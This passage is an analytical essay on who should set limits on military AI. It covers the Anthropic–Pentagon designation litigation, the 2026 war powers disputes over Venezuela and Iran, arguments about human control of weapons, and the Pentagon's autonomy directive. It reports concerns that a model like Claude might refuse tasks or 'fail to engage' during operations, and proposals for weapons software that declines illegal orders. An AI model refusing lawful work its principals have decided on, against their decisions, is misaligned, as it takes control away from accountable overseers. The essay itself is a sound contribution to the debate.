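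OpenAI's account suggests that the company kept more power to interfere than Anthropic had. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts, and it could not alter or shut down a model after delivery. Yet in a memo of 2 March, the Pentagon justified the designation partly by claiming that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation.

### Two courts and two statutes

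The Pentagon designated Anthropic under two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts. Section 3252 of Title 10 concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA) concerns the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it.

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled for Anthropic on the section 3252 designation and on the wider bans. The government's reasons were essentially those in a four-page memo of 2 March by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei. Michael wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin concluded that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also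 cited an email Michael sent Amodei on 4 March, the day after the formal designation, saying they were "very close" to a contract. An official who feared sabotage would be unlikely to write that. Lin did not require the Pentagon to buy Claude.

The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the FASCSA designation 2–1 on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas held that Anthropic manipulates Claude, in the statute's sense, by training it to refuse certain tasks. He accepted that the company had "noble intentions", according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), but held that the statute does not require a bad motive. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a defence system supported by Claude might "fail to engage". The majority also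 found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views.

The judges split only partly because the statutes differ. They also drew opposite conclusions about the government's motive and described Anthropic's power differently. Lin treated the two limits as purely contractual, since Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. The majority in Washington relied on Anthropic's ability to train the model and on past refusals. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that by then the government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the Pentagon's version after deployment, and Anthropic had resolved the refusals. The Pentagon also tests each new model before using it. Concern about refusals still has some basis, because tests can miss one that appears only in rare situations,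 but it applies to any company that trains a model.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had passed FASCSA to address threats such as foreign sabotage, not an American company that openly builds restrictions into its product. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor must accept the secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat.

Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects the court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). For now, contractors may not use Claude in work for the Pentagon, but Lin's injunction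 still blocks the wider bans (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*).

### Both sides appealed to democracy

When Hegseth announced the designation, he wrote that the commander-in-chief and the American people would determine the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, makes a more careful case for the Pentagon. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to it supplying a critical system while keeping control over lawful military uses. Voters can't remove Amodei as they can a president who misuses force.

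This is a good reason to prefer elected officials to company executives. But voters also elect Congress, which can set rules for the president and the defence secretary, so this reason does not show that those two should decide alone.

Amodei conceded much of the Pentagon's argument. He wrote that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. He defended the surveillance limit by arguing that mass domestic surveillance is incompatible with democratic values. His case for the weapons limit was mainly technical, that current models were not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons and the necessary safeguards did not exist. He thought these weapons might one day be critical to national defence and offered to help make them more reliable, though in a January essay he had warned of "AI-enabled totalitarianism".

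The technical argument, that the models are not yet reliable enough, makes the weapons limit look less like an attempt to govern. An aircraft maker isn't making defence policy when it refuses to approve a jet for a manoeuvre the jet may not survive. But the Pentagon could run its own tests after such a warning and accept the risk, whereas a contractual ban takes that choice away. More reliable models would also weaken the argument. They would not weaken the case for the surveillance limit, but that case rests on a political judgment that Anthropic has no special standing to make for the public.

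Accounts differ on how much control Anthropic wanted. Michael says that at a meeting on 4 December 2025 its leaders told the Pentagon to call the company in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought to restrict operational decisions beyond its usage policy. If Michael's account is right, the offer of exceptions is harder to defend than the limits. Commanders can plan around a fixed limit known in advance. An executive who grants or refuses an exception during an operation helps decide what the armed forces do, without a public mandate.

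Michael has also said the restrictions cover much more than two uses. On 20 November he told CNBC that Anthropic's terms forbid battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). RedState, which sides with the Pentagon in its account of the September ruling, says Anthropic had permitted weapons development.

### The case for Congress

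A week before the deadline, Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, objected in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules* (2026) that a defence secretary and a chief executive were settling the rules by haggling, with no democratic input. He also would not want Lockheed Martin to sell the military an F-35 and then choose its missions.

To separate the principle from opinions about the Trump administration, he imagines that there is a different president in 2029 and that Elon Musk's company xAI refuses to let the government use its model to process asylum claims or enforce civil rights. Many people who sided with Anthropic would want that president to be free to drop xAI.

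Rozenshtein argues on practical grounds that a contract binds only one supplier. If Anthropic holds firm, the government can buy unrestricted AI elsewhere, so only legislation can survive a change of supplier or president. OpenAI's agreement partly supports this argument. The Pentagon found a replacement within a week of his article and obtained the words "all lawful purposes", though it also accepted some restrictions.

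David Gantt, a law student at Harvard, adds that private limits may do harm even when they work. Gantt (2026), in *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law*, agrees with both of Anthropic's limits but argues as follows:

1. Laws against abuses of power usually need public exposure and outrage before legislators will act.
2. A private limit that quietly prevents an abuse also prevents the exposure and outrage.
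3. It therefore weakens the pressure for a law.
4. Private limits are less durable than laws, because a new chief executive, a new board or shareholders can abandon them.
5. So private limits can leave the public less safe in the long run.

His example is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress passed in 1978 after the Senate's Church Committee exposed domestic spying by the CIA and FBI. He argues that if the Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's terms, nobody would have protested or held a hearing, and voters would have learned less about the administration's plans.

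Anthropic's limits attracted little attention while the Pentagon accepted them, which supports the second step. But the later conflict over them gave the public the information that Gantt says a successful limit would have hidden. A company could reduce the problem by publishing its restrictions and reporting requests to remove them.

The historical example also fits surveillance better than weapons. Americans who learned that their government had spied on them could vote and lobby for a law. The likely victims of an autonomous weapon are foreigners, who can do neither. Waiting for outrage, which might never come, would expose them to the danger first.

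Anthropic has so far kept its limits, although it told the California court that the full set of bans could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. Its shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. Shareholders can now add to the pressure that Gantt described. Gantt also notes that Anthropic has weakened its voluntary safety policy before.

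### The right to refuse a sale

Rozenshtein, Thayer and Amodei all accept that a company may decline to work for the military and that the military may choose another supplier. Amodei offered to help with the transition. If both sides had done no more than this, Anthropic would have lost the contract and kept its limits.

The designation went further by barring other contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon. Some exclusion could be reasonable, since the department has to know that the parts of its systems work together. But a right to refuse gives a company little protection if the government can declare it a security risk for refusing. Henderson's objection therefore matters even to people who think Anthropic's limits were wrong.

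The strongest defence of private limits is that they may be the only ones available while Congress fails to act. A company that believes its product will cause wrongful deaths is not excused by legislators' delay. Gantt answers that the illusion of protection is more dangerous than an obvious lack of it. That is persuasive about limits nobody can enforce, but less so about refusing to supply a model at all. A refusal protects people to the extent that the government cannot easily replace the model.

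A supplier's limit on military use has the weakest claim to democratic legitimacy when it is most effective. If the Pentagon can buy an equally good model from several other companies, one company's refusal does little to restrict elected leaders or to protect anyone. If only one company can supply the model, its refusal may prevent real harm, but it also gives an unelected company executive a veto over defence policy.

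### When the law has not addressed the technology

The case for "all lawful uses" as a standard of legitimacy can run like this:

1. Elected leaders should decide how the state uses force, provided that they obey the law.
2. The law contains the limits that the public's representatives have chosen.
3. A supplier that forbids a lawful use puts its own limits in their place.
4. So a supplier that sells AI to the armed forces should allow all lawful uses.

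The second premise is weak where legislators have never considered the use in question. Amodei's example is that the US government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. When people had to read these records, the labour limited how many lives they could examine. AI can combine the records into a profile of anyone, so the same law now permits far more surveillance in practice. Shereshevsky has a similar concern about targeting, that software can remove the restraint that came from the difficulty of finding lawful targets.

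Congress has required reports on autonomous weapons but, as Rozenshtein observed in February, has not set substantive rules on which uses of AI the military may pursue. The law of war applies, but the specific American requirements come mainly from the Pentagon's own directive. If a future secretary withdrew the directive, many more uses would count as lawful without any vote in Congress. The Pentagon would then have widened its own rights under every contract with an "any lawful use" clause, except where a contract kept the older rules in force, as OpenAI says its contract does.

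A defender of the standard can reply that Congress's silence often counts as permission, because Congress passes a defence budget every year and can forbid any use it dislikes. That is reasonable for a translation tool, which no more needs its own vote than a new rifle does, but not for software that selects human targets or monitors a whole population.

The standard also relies largely on the government's own lawyers, who usually work in secret, to judge what is lawful. Lawfulness is therefore only a minimum condition for legitimate use.

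### An executive order, a statute and a contract

A sentence such as "no AI system may select a human target without an officer's approval" would have different force in each of the three instruments.

| Instrument | Who agrees to it | How it can end | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order or Pentagon directive | The president or appointed officials | The executive replaces it, without a vote | Officials inside the executive, who may also grant waivers |
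| Statute | Congress, normally with the president's signature | Congress repeals or amends it | Courts and Congress, if they learn of a breach |
| Contract | Officials and a company | It expires, or either side ends or renegotiates it | The company, by ending the contract or blocking a use |

An executive order has some democratic standing because voters chose the president, but it leaves the executive to restrain itself. Presidential orders can also change policy quickly. Several agencies began removing Claude on 27 February, the day Trump issued his order.

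A statute has the best claim to public consent and lasts longer, but legislators can lose control over how it is interpreted. When Rozenshtein wrote, the government had issued only one FASCSA order, against a Swiss cybersecurity firm with reported Russian ties. Months later, two judges let the Pentagon use the same act against an American company over a contract dispute. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) argues that the court relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to different threats. If Frazier is right, the executive used a statute's authority for something Congress had not decided. Officials can also neglect a clear statute, as the decline of the Pentagon's civilian-harm programme suggests.

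A contract has the weakest democratic standing, because neither the public nor its representatives need to see the terms. Enforcing it depends heavily on technology. Anthropic could not observe a breach of its limits, and Gantt doubts that a court would order a president to stop using AI in a military operation. If OpenAI's monitoring works as described, it could detect a forbidden use as it happens, sooner than any court or committee could.

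Rozenshtein suggests that Congress could specify by statute what companies must and must not build into the AI systems they sell to the government. The supplier would then enforce a limit that elected representatives had chosen. OpenAI has moved towards this position. In principles published in July, it backed legislation on the highest-risk military uses of AI and wrote that companies should "help inform those decisions, not make them alone", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Such a law would still need an exception for emergencies, and Congress would have to decide who could grant it, so that commanders did not have to call the company.

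## Where the two standards conflict and where one supports the other

A statute that required officers to approve every human target would satisfy both standards, because elected representatives would set the rule and a person would apply it in each attack. The standards conflict when a legislature permits weapons to attack without such approval, or when officers carefully approve strikes in a war that no legislature authorised.

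### Four combinations

The table uses the strict form of human control, in which a competent person approves each attack. It also assumes that the attacks comply with the law of war.

| Case | Human control? | Democratic authorisation and accountability? |
|---|---|---|
| A legislature authorises a war, and officers approve each strike | Yes, if the officers have enough information and time, and the power to refuse | Yes, if legislators also consented to the weapons and rules and can check how the armed forces use them |
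| A legislature authorises a war and expressly permits autonomous weapons | No, though a looser form of the standard would accept narrow limits set before launch | Yes, if legislators can check how the armed forces use the weapons |
| Officers approve each strike in a war that no legislature approved | Yes, if the officers have enough information and time, and the power to refuse | No |
| An unaccountable ruler sends out autonomous weapons | No | No |

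Human control is not sufficient for legitimacy, because officers can carefully approve every strike in a war their government had no right to start. Democratic authorisation is not sufficient either, because a parliament might let commanders use Wood's anti-tank weapon, which cannot tell a tank from a bulldozer, on farmland at harvest time. Meeting both standards does not guarantee a rightful attack, since a parliament can vote for a war of conquest.

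It is harder to say whether either standard is necessary. Missile defence is a good test case because a person may have no time to approve anything.

### When approval would be too slow

The philosopher Seumas Miller (2025) would ban weapons that nobody can override, and prefers human approval of each attack wherever that works. But he accepts that weapons with a human on the loop may be justified in three situations:

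- The operator has enough time and information to judge each engagement and stop it.
- So many enemy aircraft attack at once that nobody can judge each one, but a commander can decide whether to start the automatic defence and can halt it at any time.
- A single attacker arrives too fast for anyone to make an informed decision. Shooting it down may kill some civilians nearby, but letting it through would kill far more.

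Miller regards the mass attack and the single fast attacker as moral dilemmas, because the weapon might, for example, mistake an ally's aircraft for the enemy's. He holds the commanders who choose to deploy it jointly responsible for what it does.

With the single fast attacker, the operator can press the override but has no good basis for doing so. Nearly all the control lies in the earlier decision to deploy the weapon and in the limits on its use, so Miller's requirement that somebody be able to override it adds little. Human approval of each engagement cannot be necessary for legitimacy unless a city must accept being hit.

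Democratic authorisation is easier to reconcile with fast combat than human control of targeting is, because legislators can approve a missile-defence system in advance. An invaded country may have to fight before its parliament can meet, but the parliament can vote on the war soon afterwards.

Missile defence is an easy case in one respect, because a missile has no crew. Miller's mass attack involves piloted aircraft, so the dignity argument applies to it. A person who accepts that argument could still permit the defence as the lesser wrong, but would have to accept that it wrongs the aircrews.

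### Venezuela and Iran

In 2026 the United States used force against Venezuela and Iran without a prior vote in Congress. According to Admiral Cooper, humans kept the final authority over targets in Iran. If officers also approved the strikes in Venezuela, both operations had human approval but lacked democratic authorisation. The Pentagon reportedly used Claude in both, which raises questions about the quality of that approval, but better approval would not have made up for the lack of a vote.

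The US Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war and makes the president commander-in-chief. Congress passed the War Powers Resolution in 1973 over President Nixon's veto. As Time summarises it, the resolution requires presidents to notify Congress within 48 hours of deploying forces and to end hostilities within 60 to 90 days unless Congress authorises them.

On 3 January American forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and his wife. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that even Republican leaders in Congress said they had no advance notice, and that officials gave classified briefings only afterwards. In the Senate debate of 8 January, a supporter of a resolution to limit further operations complained that Trump had waged war "without authorization, without notification to Congress" (Congressional Record, 2026).

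That day the Senate voted 52–47 to advance the resolution, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate advances Venezuela war powers resolution in rare rebuke of Trump* (2026). *Senate Republicans Flip, Back Trump's Venezuela Venture in War Powers Vote* (2026) reports that six days later enough Republicans had changed sides to produce a 50–50 tie, which Vice President JD Vance broke in Trump's favour. According to Al Jazeera's *US Senate defeats war powers resolution designed to rein in Trump*, Secretary of State Marco Rubio had meanwhile promised in a letter that Trump would seek authorisation before any major military operation in Venezuela, "circumstances permitting".

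The administration argued that the raid was a judicial operation to bring Maduro to trial on drug charges, not a military one. Senator Tim Kaine, who led the Democrats' efforts, and other supporters of the resolution replied that a large fleet was blockading Venezuela and had spent months firing on boats, according to KSL's *Senate narrowly blocks effort to rein in Trump's Venezuela war powers*. The administration's argument is also too broad, because it would let a president avoid Congress by having a foreign leader charged with a crime before an attack.

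Congress received more formal notice about Iran. The administration sent the 48-hour notification, then a report at the 60-day mark acknowledging that hostilities had begun on 28 February, according to Brookings. But it never obtained authorisation. The president's supporters and officials gave several legal reasons why he did not need it or could continue without it:

- Self-defence: Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said in April that Trump was defending the country against an imminent nuclear threat, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports.
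- Limited scope: House Speaker Mike Johnson said "We are not at war" and described an operation of limited scope and duration, according to JURIST's *US Senate rejects war powers resolution on Iran* (2026).
- The ceasefire: officials claimed that the 60-day clock had paused, according to News From The States. In June a White House official said that since the ceasefire of 7 April there had been no hostilities from which to withdraw, as the BBC's *Congress passes war powers measure for first time, rebuking Trump's war with* reports.
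- The form of the resolution: the 1973 law lets Congress order a withdrawal by a concurrent resolution, which both chambers pass but the president does not sign. Administrations of both parties have called this unconstitutional, according to CBS News' *Iran war powers measure again falls short in Senate*.

An imminent threat can justify acting before a vote, but not fighting for months without one. An operation with 13,000 targets in 38 days is hard to call limited. The ceasefire is a better argument, because it came before the 60-day deadline. But the two sides exchanged fire again in the Strait of Hormuz in May, and Lawfare describes the administration as continuing military operations past the deadline.

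The objection to concurrent resolutions has the firmest legal basis. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that such a measure has legal effect only if it goes to the president for signature or veto, according to Prothom Alo's *US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war, rebuking Trump*. Congress may therefore have been unable to end the war by concurrent resolution, but that does not mean it had authorised the war.

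Congress voted on the Iran war many times. In March the House voted 219–212 against a resolution to stop it. On 30 April, as the 60-day deadline arrived, the Senate rejected another by 50–47, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Rejects War Powers Bid as Iran Conflict Hits 60 Days* (2026). On 23 June the Senate voted 50–48 for a concurrent resolution that the House had already passed, as Jewish Insider's *Senate approves House-passed Iran war powers resolution in largely symbolic move* (2026) reports. That resolution, U.S. Congress' *H. Con. Res. 86* (2026), directs the president to remove American forces from hostilities against Iran, except those that may be needed to defend the United States or its allies from imminent attack.

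This was the first time both chambers had passed such a resolution. A White House official attributed the result to the absence of two Republican senators, and Trump ignored the resolution, according to Murray in *Senate GOP tanks new resolution blocking Trump’s war in Iran*. The House passed another in September by 220 to 204, but the Senate rejected it on 19 November by 51 to 48. That was the Senate's 15th such vote in 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *US Senate Republicans block resolution seeking to end Trump's military operations* (2026).

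Voting against stopping the war is not the same as authorising it, but some legislators treated it as a vote for the war. The Democratic senator John Fetterman wrote, "My vote is Operation Epic Fury," using the administration's name for the war (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026). If a war needs consent, its supporters must find a majority before it starts. Once a president has started one without consent, its opponents need a majority to object and two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto of a binding resolution. A president with the support of just over a third of one chamber can therefore continue a war that most of Congress opposes.

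Funding partly reverses this advantage, because the government cannot spend new money until Congress agrees. By 13 November the war had cost $48.3 billion, according to the Pentagon. Democrats planned to use a funding deadline of 11 December to restrict offensive operations. Josh Hawley and Thom Tillis, two Republican senators who voted against the November resolution, suggested they might act through funding instead. Senator Peter Welch warned that the president could still move money within the Pentagon.

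Republicans suffered sweeping losses in the midterm elections on 3 November. WFTV's *Senate Republicans block latest Democratic effort to end the war in Iran* reports that about six in ten voters in an AP survey of more than 100,000 called the military action against Iran the wrong decision. Accountability can therefore work to some extent even where authorisation has failed. But the bombing had begun eight months before the election, and 16 days after it the Senate still voted against ending the war.

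### People who can refuse

Although human control did nothing to secure a vote on these wars, it may protect democracy in another way:

1. A ruler who wants to use violence on a large scale needs many people to carry it out.
2. Those people can refuse, and a ruler who expects them to refuse may hold back.
3. Autonomous weapons let a few people do what once took thousands.
4. They therefore remove a limit on rulers, including elected leaders who want to keep power illegally.
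5. So a democracy has a reason to keep many people involved in the use of force.

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei argues that autocracies depend on people to carry out their orders, and that people often have limits to how inhumane they will be. His main fear about autonomous weapons is too few "fingers on the button", so that a handful of people could operate an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation. He thinks democracies are at risk too, because the safeguards that stop armed forces from turning on their own population may fail when so few operators are needed.

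But Amodei does not want democracies to give up these weapons, which he considers important for defending countries such as Ukraine and Taiwan. He suggests more direct oversight, perhaps by branches of government other than the executive.

The idea behind the argument is older than AI. Governments that relied on mass armies had to give citizens a reason to fight, and affordable muskets helped ordinary people challenge elites who had monopolised violence. A government with an army of machines does not have to give its forces a reason to fight, and they will not desert because a war lacks legitimacy.

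In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) appeal to human dignity rather than democracy to defend a soldier's ability to refuse. They are willing to assume that machines will follow the law of war better than soldiers do. But that law permits attacks on lawful targets without requiring them, so a soldier who may shoot can also decide not to.

Shany and Shereshevsky borrow an example from the philosopher Michael Walzer. While fighting in the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell saw an enemy soldier run along the top of a trench, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Shooting him would have been lawful, but Orwell held his fire, partly because a man in that state looked to him like a "fellow-creature" and not a fascist. An autonomous weapon would attack every lawful target it was set to attack, and nobody facing it could hope to be spared. Shany and Shereshevsky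 think it matters that a human soldier could choose not to shoot, even if he did so on a whim rather than out of compassion.

Shany and Shereshevsky concede that if autonomous weapons greatly reduced suffering, that might outweigh the loss of choice. They also concede that engineers might build machines that sometimes spare lawful targets, which would weaken the argument, but they see few signs that states plan to build them.

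They do not extend the argument to decision-support systems, because an officer who defers to software has still chosen to defer. For them, a formal ability to say no is enough. But that ability does little to check a ruler unless people are willing to use it and the ruler needs many of them. When 20 people with Maven do work that once took 2,000, a human is still in the loop, but a commander who wants an unlawful list of targets has 1,980 fewer people to persuade. Decision-support software can therefore weaken this protection even when no autonomous weapons are used.

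Soldiers seldom refuse orders. They face pressure from commanders and comrades, and the perpetrators of the 20th century's worst atrocities found plenty of people to help them. But a few refusals at the right moment can matter a great deal. During the Soviet coup of August 1991, members of an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. In Beijing in 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters, but other officers obeyed and the massacre went ahead. Refusal stops a ruler only if enough people join in or the ruler can't replace them. The possibility of refusal may also keep rulers from giving some orders, though nobody can count those cases.

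The risk of refusing an order depends on the political system. Under the customary law of war, superior orders do not excuse a soldier who knew that an act was unlawful, or should have known because it was manifestly so. Military manuals in several countries, including Britain, India and South Africa, tell soldiers to disobey illegal orders. A soldier who does so in a democracy can appeal to independent courts and a free press, but under a dictator may face prison or death. Human control requires the power to refuse, so it depends on democratic institutions, which also depend on human control.

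Another objection is that machines could refuse orders too. Grimal and Pollard have suggested that military software could warn an operator that an order seems illegal, or decline to carry it out. Fear of a court martial or a wish to impress comrades would not affect its decision. But whoever controls the software could remove its ability to refuse from a million drones with one update, whereas a ruler has to persuade or replace soldiers one by one.

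Governments may also see refusal as a defect, as the Pentagon did in its dispute with Anthropic. A legislature could require weapons to refuse certain orders and let another branch control changes to that rule. This might work, but the protection would then come from the separation of powers rather than the machine's judgment.

The objection that refusal can defy elected leaders is more serious, because an army that fought only the wars its officers liked would threaten democracy. A soldier who won't fire on peaceful protesters is upholding limits that the law already sets. A soldier who spares a half-dressed enemy acts within the law of war, though a commander could still punish the disobedience under national military law. But a general who refuses to fight a war that parliament has authorised puts personal judgment above the voters' choice. Refusal can therefore be defended as a protection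 of democracy when soldiers are ordered to fire on peaceful protesters, but that defence doesn't extend to the general.

This argument depends on how many independent people a leader needs in order to use force, so it does not require a person to approve every attack. A million armed drones could help a president to seize power even if one loyal officer approved every target, whereas a warship's automatic defences cannot, however quickly they fire. A democracy might therefore do more to protect itself by limiting the size of its drone forces and requiring several officials to activate them than by having one officer approve each attack.

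### Wars that cost the attacker fewer lives

Autonomous weapons might also weaken democratic control more gradually, by making war cheaper for politicians:

1. Voters and legislators oppose wars partly because their own soldiers die in them.
2. Weapons without crews reduce those deaths.
3. So governments can start and prolong wars with less opposition.
4. So legislatures will use their power to refuse consent less often.

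The argument applies equally to remote-controlled drones and long-range missiles. Human approval of each strike does not answer it, because the officer who approves the target may be thousands of miles away and safe.

The debate on Iran partly supports this. In March several members of Congress saw no need for authorisation because the United States was attacking from the air. Hawley said that ground troops would require it. His view on whether Congress had to vote depended on the danger to American soldiers, not on how many people the attacks might kill.

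Survey evidence is less direct. In Horowitz's 2015 experiment, support for autonomous weapons was 20 points higher when he presented them as protecting American soldiers, but the descriptions also differed in the weapons' purpose and effectiveness. The experiment measured approval of a weapon, and people may approve of a safer weapon without supporting another war.

Experts may become more cautious when AI is involved. Shany and Shereshevsky cite an experiment by Michael Horowitz and Erik Lin-Greenberg in which national security experts were less likely to start military action when AI had analysed the intelligence than when human analysts had. That caution might disappear as experts learn to trust the software.

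The Iran war suggests that economic harm also turns voters against wars, and that soldiers' deaths may not be their main objection. By the middle of May the war had killed 13 American service members and injured 404, low figures for a campaign of that size, but voters complained about its effect on the economy, especially fuel prices. A war between machines could raise fuel prices just as much by closing a shipping route.

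However, economic pain does not restrain every use of force. The 2025 strikes on suspected drug boats had no effect that most Americans would notice, and a majority of those surveyed approved of using force against suspected traffickers. The two polls used different questions about different enemies, so they cannot show that economic pain explains the gap in approval. But the argument that people restrain war less when they suffer less from it seems most convincing for small, repeated operations, which neither kill many of the attacker's soldiers nor disrupt its economy.

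In *A Case for 'Killer Robots'*, Arandjelović takes the opposite view, that autonomous weapons could lead to fewer and less deadly wars. He expects all the major powers to acquire them, because much of the research is public and spies will obtain the rest. A battle between two robot armies would then achieve very little, so neither side would have much reason to start one. A weaker state without robots would be foolish to fight, so it would submit, and people who would have died in battle would live. He adds that concern for its international reputation would often deter the stronger state from invading.

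His argument about the major powers assumes that the robots would fight only each other. But the winning side could then destroy power stations or occupy cities, and that prospect would give it a reason to start a war. His argument about weaker states counts a conquest without resistance as a success for peace. He calls such an occupation undesirable but thinks the alternative is the same occupation with more deaths. But weaker countries sometimes win by inflicting more losses than the invader will accept. A weapon that made such resistance futile would save lives in some wars by taking away a people's ability to govern itself.

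### Whether to require both

Because the standards answer different questions, it is natural to combine them. Suchman would go further and make democratic control of the decision to go to war part of meaningful human control, but keeping the standards separate makes it easier to see which one has failed.

A combined standard gives plausible answers in three of the four cases. It permits human-approved strikes in an authorised war if the war is just and the attacks are lawful. It rules out the unauthorised war and the unaccountable ruler's autonomous strikes. It can also permit missile defence if legislators approve the system in advance and commanders set strict limits.

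The two standards can conflict when a legislature votes to remove human approval. Suppose a parliament, after a full debate, passes a law that lets drones attack anyone carrying a weapon in a closed border zone. An opposition member objects that a person should approve each attack, and a minister answers that the country has just decided otherwise. Who is right depends on the purpose of human approval.

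If human control is meant to ensure that someone is responsible, parliament can meet the objection by naming the officials who will answer for the drones' attacks and keeping the weapons within limits those officials understand. If it is meant to ensure that attacks are lawful, parliament's vote cannot change what the law of war requires, but tests could meet the objection if they showed that the drones can tell a fighter from a shepherd with a rifle and recognise someone who is surrendering.

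If human approval protects the dignity of the people under attack, parliament has no power to waive it, because the right belongs to the people in the border zone, who did not elect its members. Someone who accepts the dignity argument will consider the vote as irrelevant as a vote to torture prisoners, while someone who rejects it will think the opposition member is trying to overrule the voters. Combining the standards does not resolve this disagreement, because both sides can accept the combination and still disagree about which standard should prevail.

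If human approval protects parliament itself, by ensuring that the government needs many people to use force, then parliament is entitled to give up that safeguard, but it may be unable to restore it. A later parliament could repeal the law that waived human approval. If the government ignored the repeal, however, enforcing it would depend on soldiers and police willing to disobey the government, and a large enough drone force might leave them little power to stop the government. An expiry date in the law would help while the government still obeyed the law. A cap on the number of drones would help even if the government stopped obeying it, provided that parliament could count the drones.

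## How the two standards enter law and diplomacy

Most written rules on human control of weapons come from the executive branch, which can also change them. In the United States, the main one is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. In 2026, President Trump ordered another revision, and committees in both chambers of Congress drafted statutes on the same subject.

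### What the Pentagon's directive requires

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) adds a review to the ordinary process for buying weapons. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development starts. A second approval is required before the armed forces field it, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research and engineering. The officials check that the design allows appropriate levels of human judgment, that the weapon will operate only within the time and area its commander intends, and that it has been tested in realistic conditions. Government lawyers must also have reviewed it.

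Many weapons are exempt from this procedure. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt because an operator picks the target or the particular group of targets. Defences that fire at objects under an operator's supervision are also exempt when they protect bases, crewed vehicles or drones from attacks that are too fast or too numerous. This second exemption resembles Miller's case for missile defence. The loitering munition in the radar example would need the review, because a type of target, such as a model of tank, does not count as a particular group.

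The directive also requires officials to review an approved weapon again if changes to its algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets take it beyond what they originally approved.

Any of the four officials involved may ask the deputy secretary of defence for an urgent-need waiver. The waiver clause covers the senior approvals and related checks but does not mention the separate duty to design weapons for human judgment, so that duty seems to still apply. Once the review is waived, however, none of the senior officials has to verify that the designers have fulfilled this duty.

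The directive's glossary defines "failure" but not "appropriate levels of human judgment". According to the glossary, minimising failures means reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". The officials who approve a weapon decide how much risk is acceptable. Simpson and Müller's fairness test was stricter, because it required the risk to civilians to be as low as technology allows.

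### Why senators and officials wanted a new version

At a Senate hearing on the 2027 budget, Republican Senator Joni Ernst complained that policy was lagging behind the weapons, Navy Times reports. The administration had asked for $55 billion for the Defense Autonomous Working Group, which develops uncrewed vehicles and autonomous weapons and had a budget of $225 million that year. Ernst worried that the armed forces were connecting AI-driven targeting to autonomous munitions faster than the directive's drafters had expected. Officials review weapons one at a time, so they may miss the risks of combining software that proposes targets with drones that attack them.

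Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, agreed that the directive "absolutely needs updating". He cited better technology, adversaries' capabilities and lessons from the war with Iran. He wanted the rules to distinguish between levels of risk and expected them to change more often than in the past. His reasons could support either looser or tighter rules. Elissa Slotkin, a Democrat, said that Congress should set the outer limits and that private companies should not decide the rules.

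In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, Trump ordered Hegseth to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes this as the directive's first fixed revision cycle. The deadline for the update was 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised version by early December.

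Some of the new policy may never become public, because the memorandum also calls for a classified annex. Legislators should at least hear about a new directive, because an earlier law requires the Pentagon to brief the defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026, *The NDAA*).

The memorandum traces public trust in the armed forces to a chain of accountability that runs "from our democratic process through civilian and military leadership" to the troops. This resembles the argument that electing the executive is enough, and it gives Congress no separate role. The memorandum also defines "controllability" as being able to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. Under that definition, officials could call a weapon controllable because they can fix it after a bad strike, but supporters of meaningful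 human control want someone to be able to prevent the strike.

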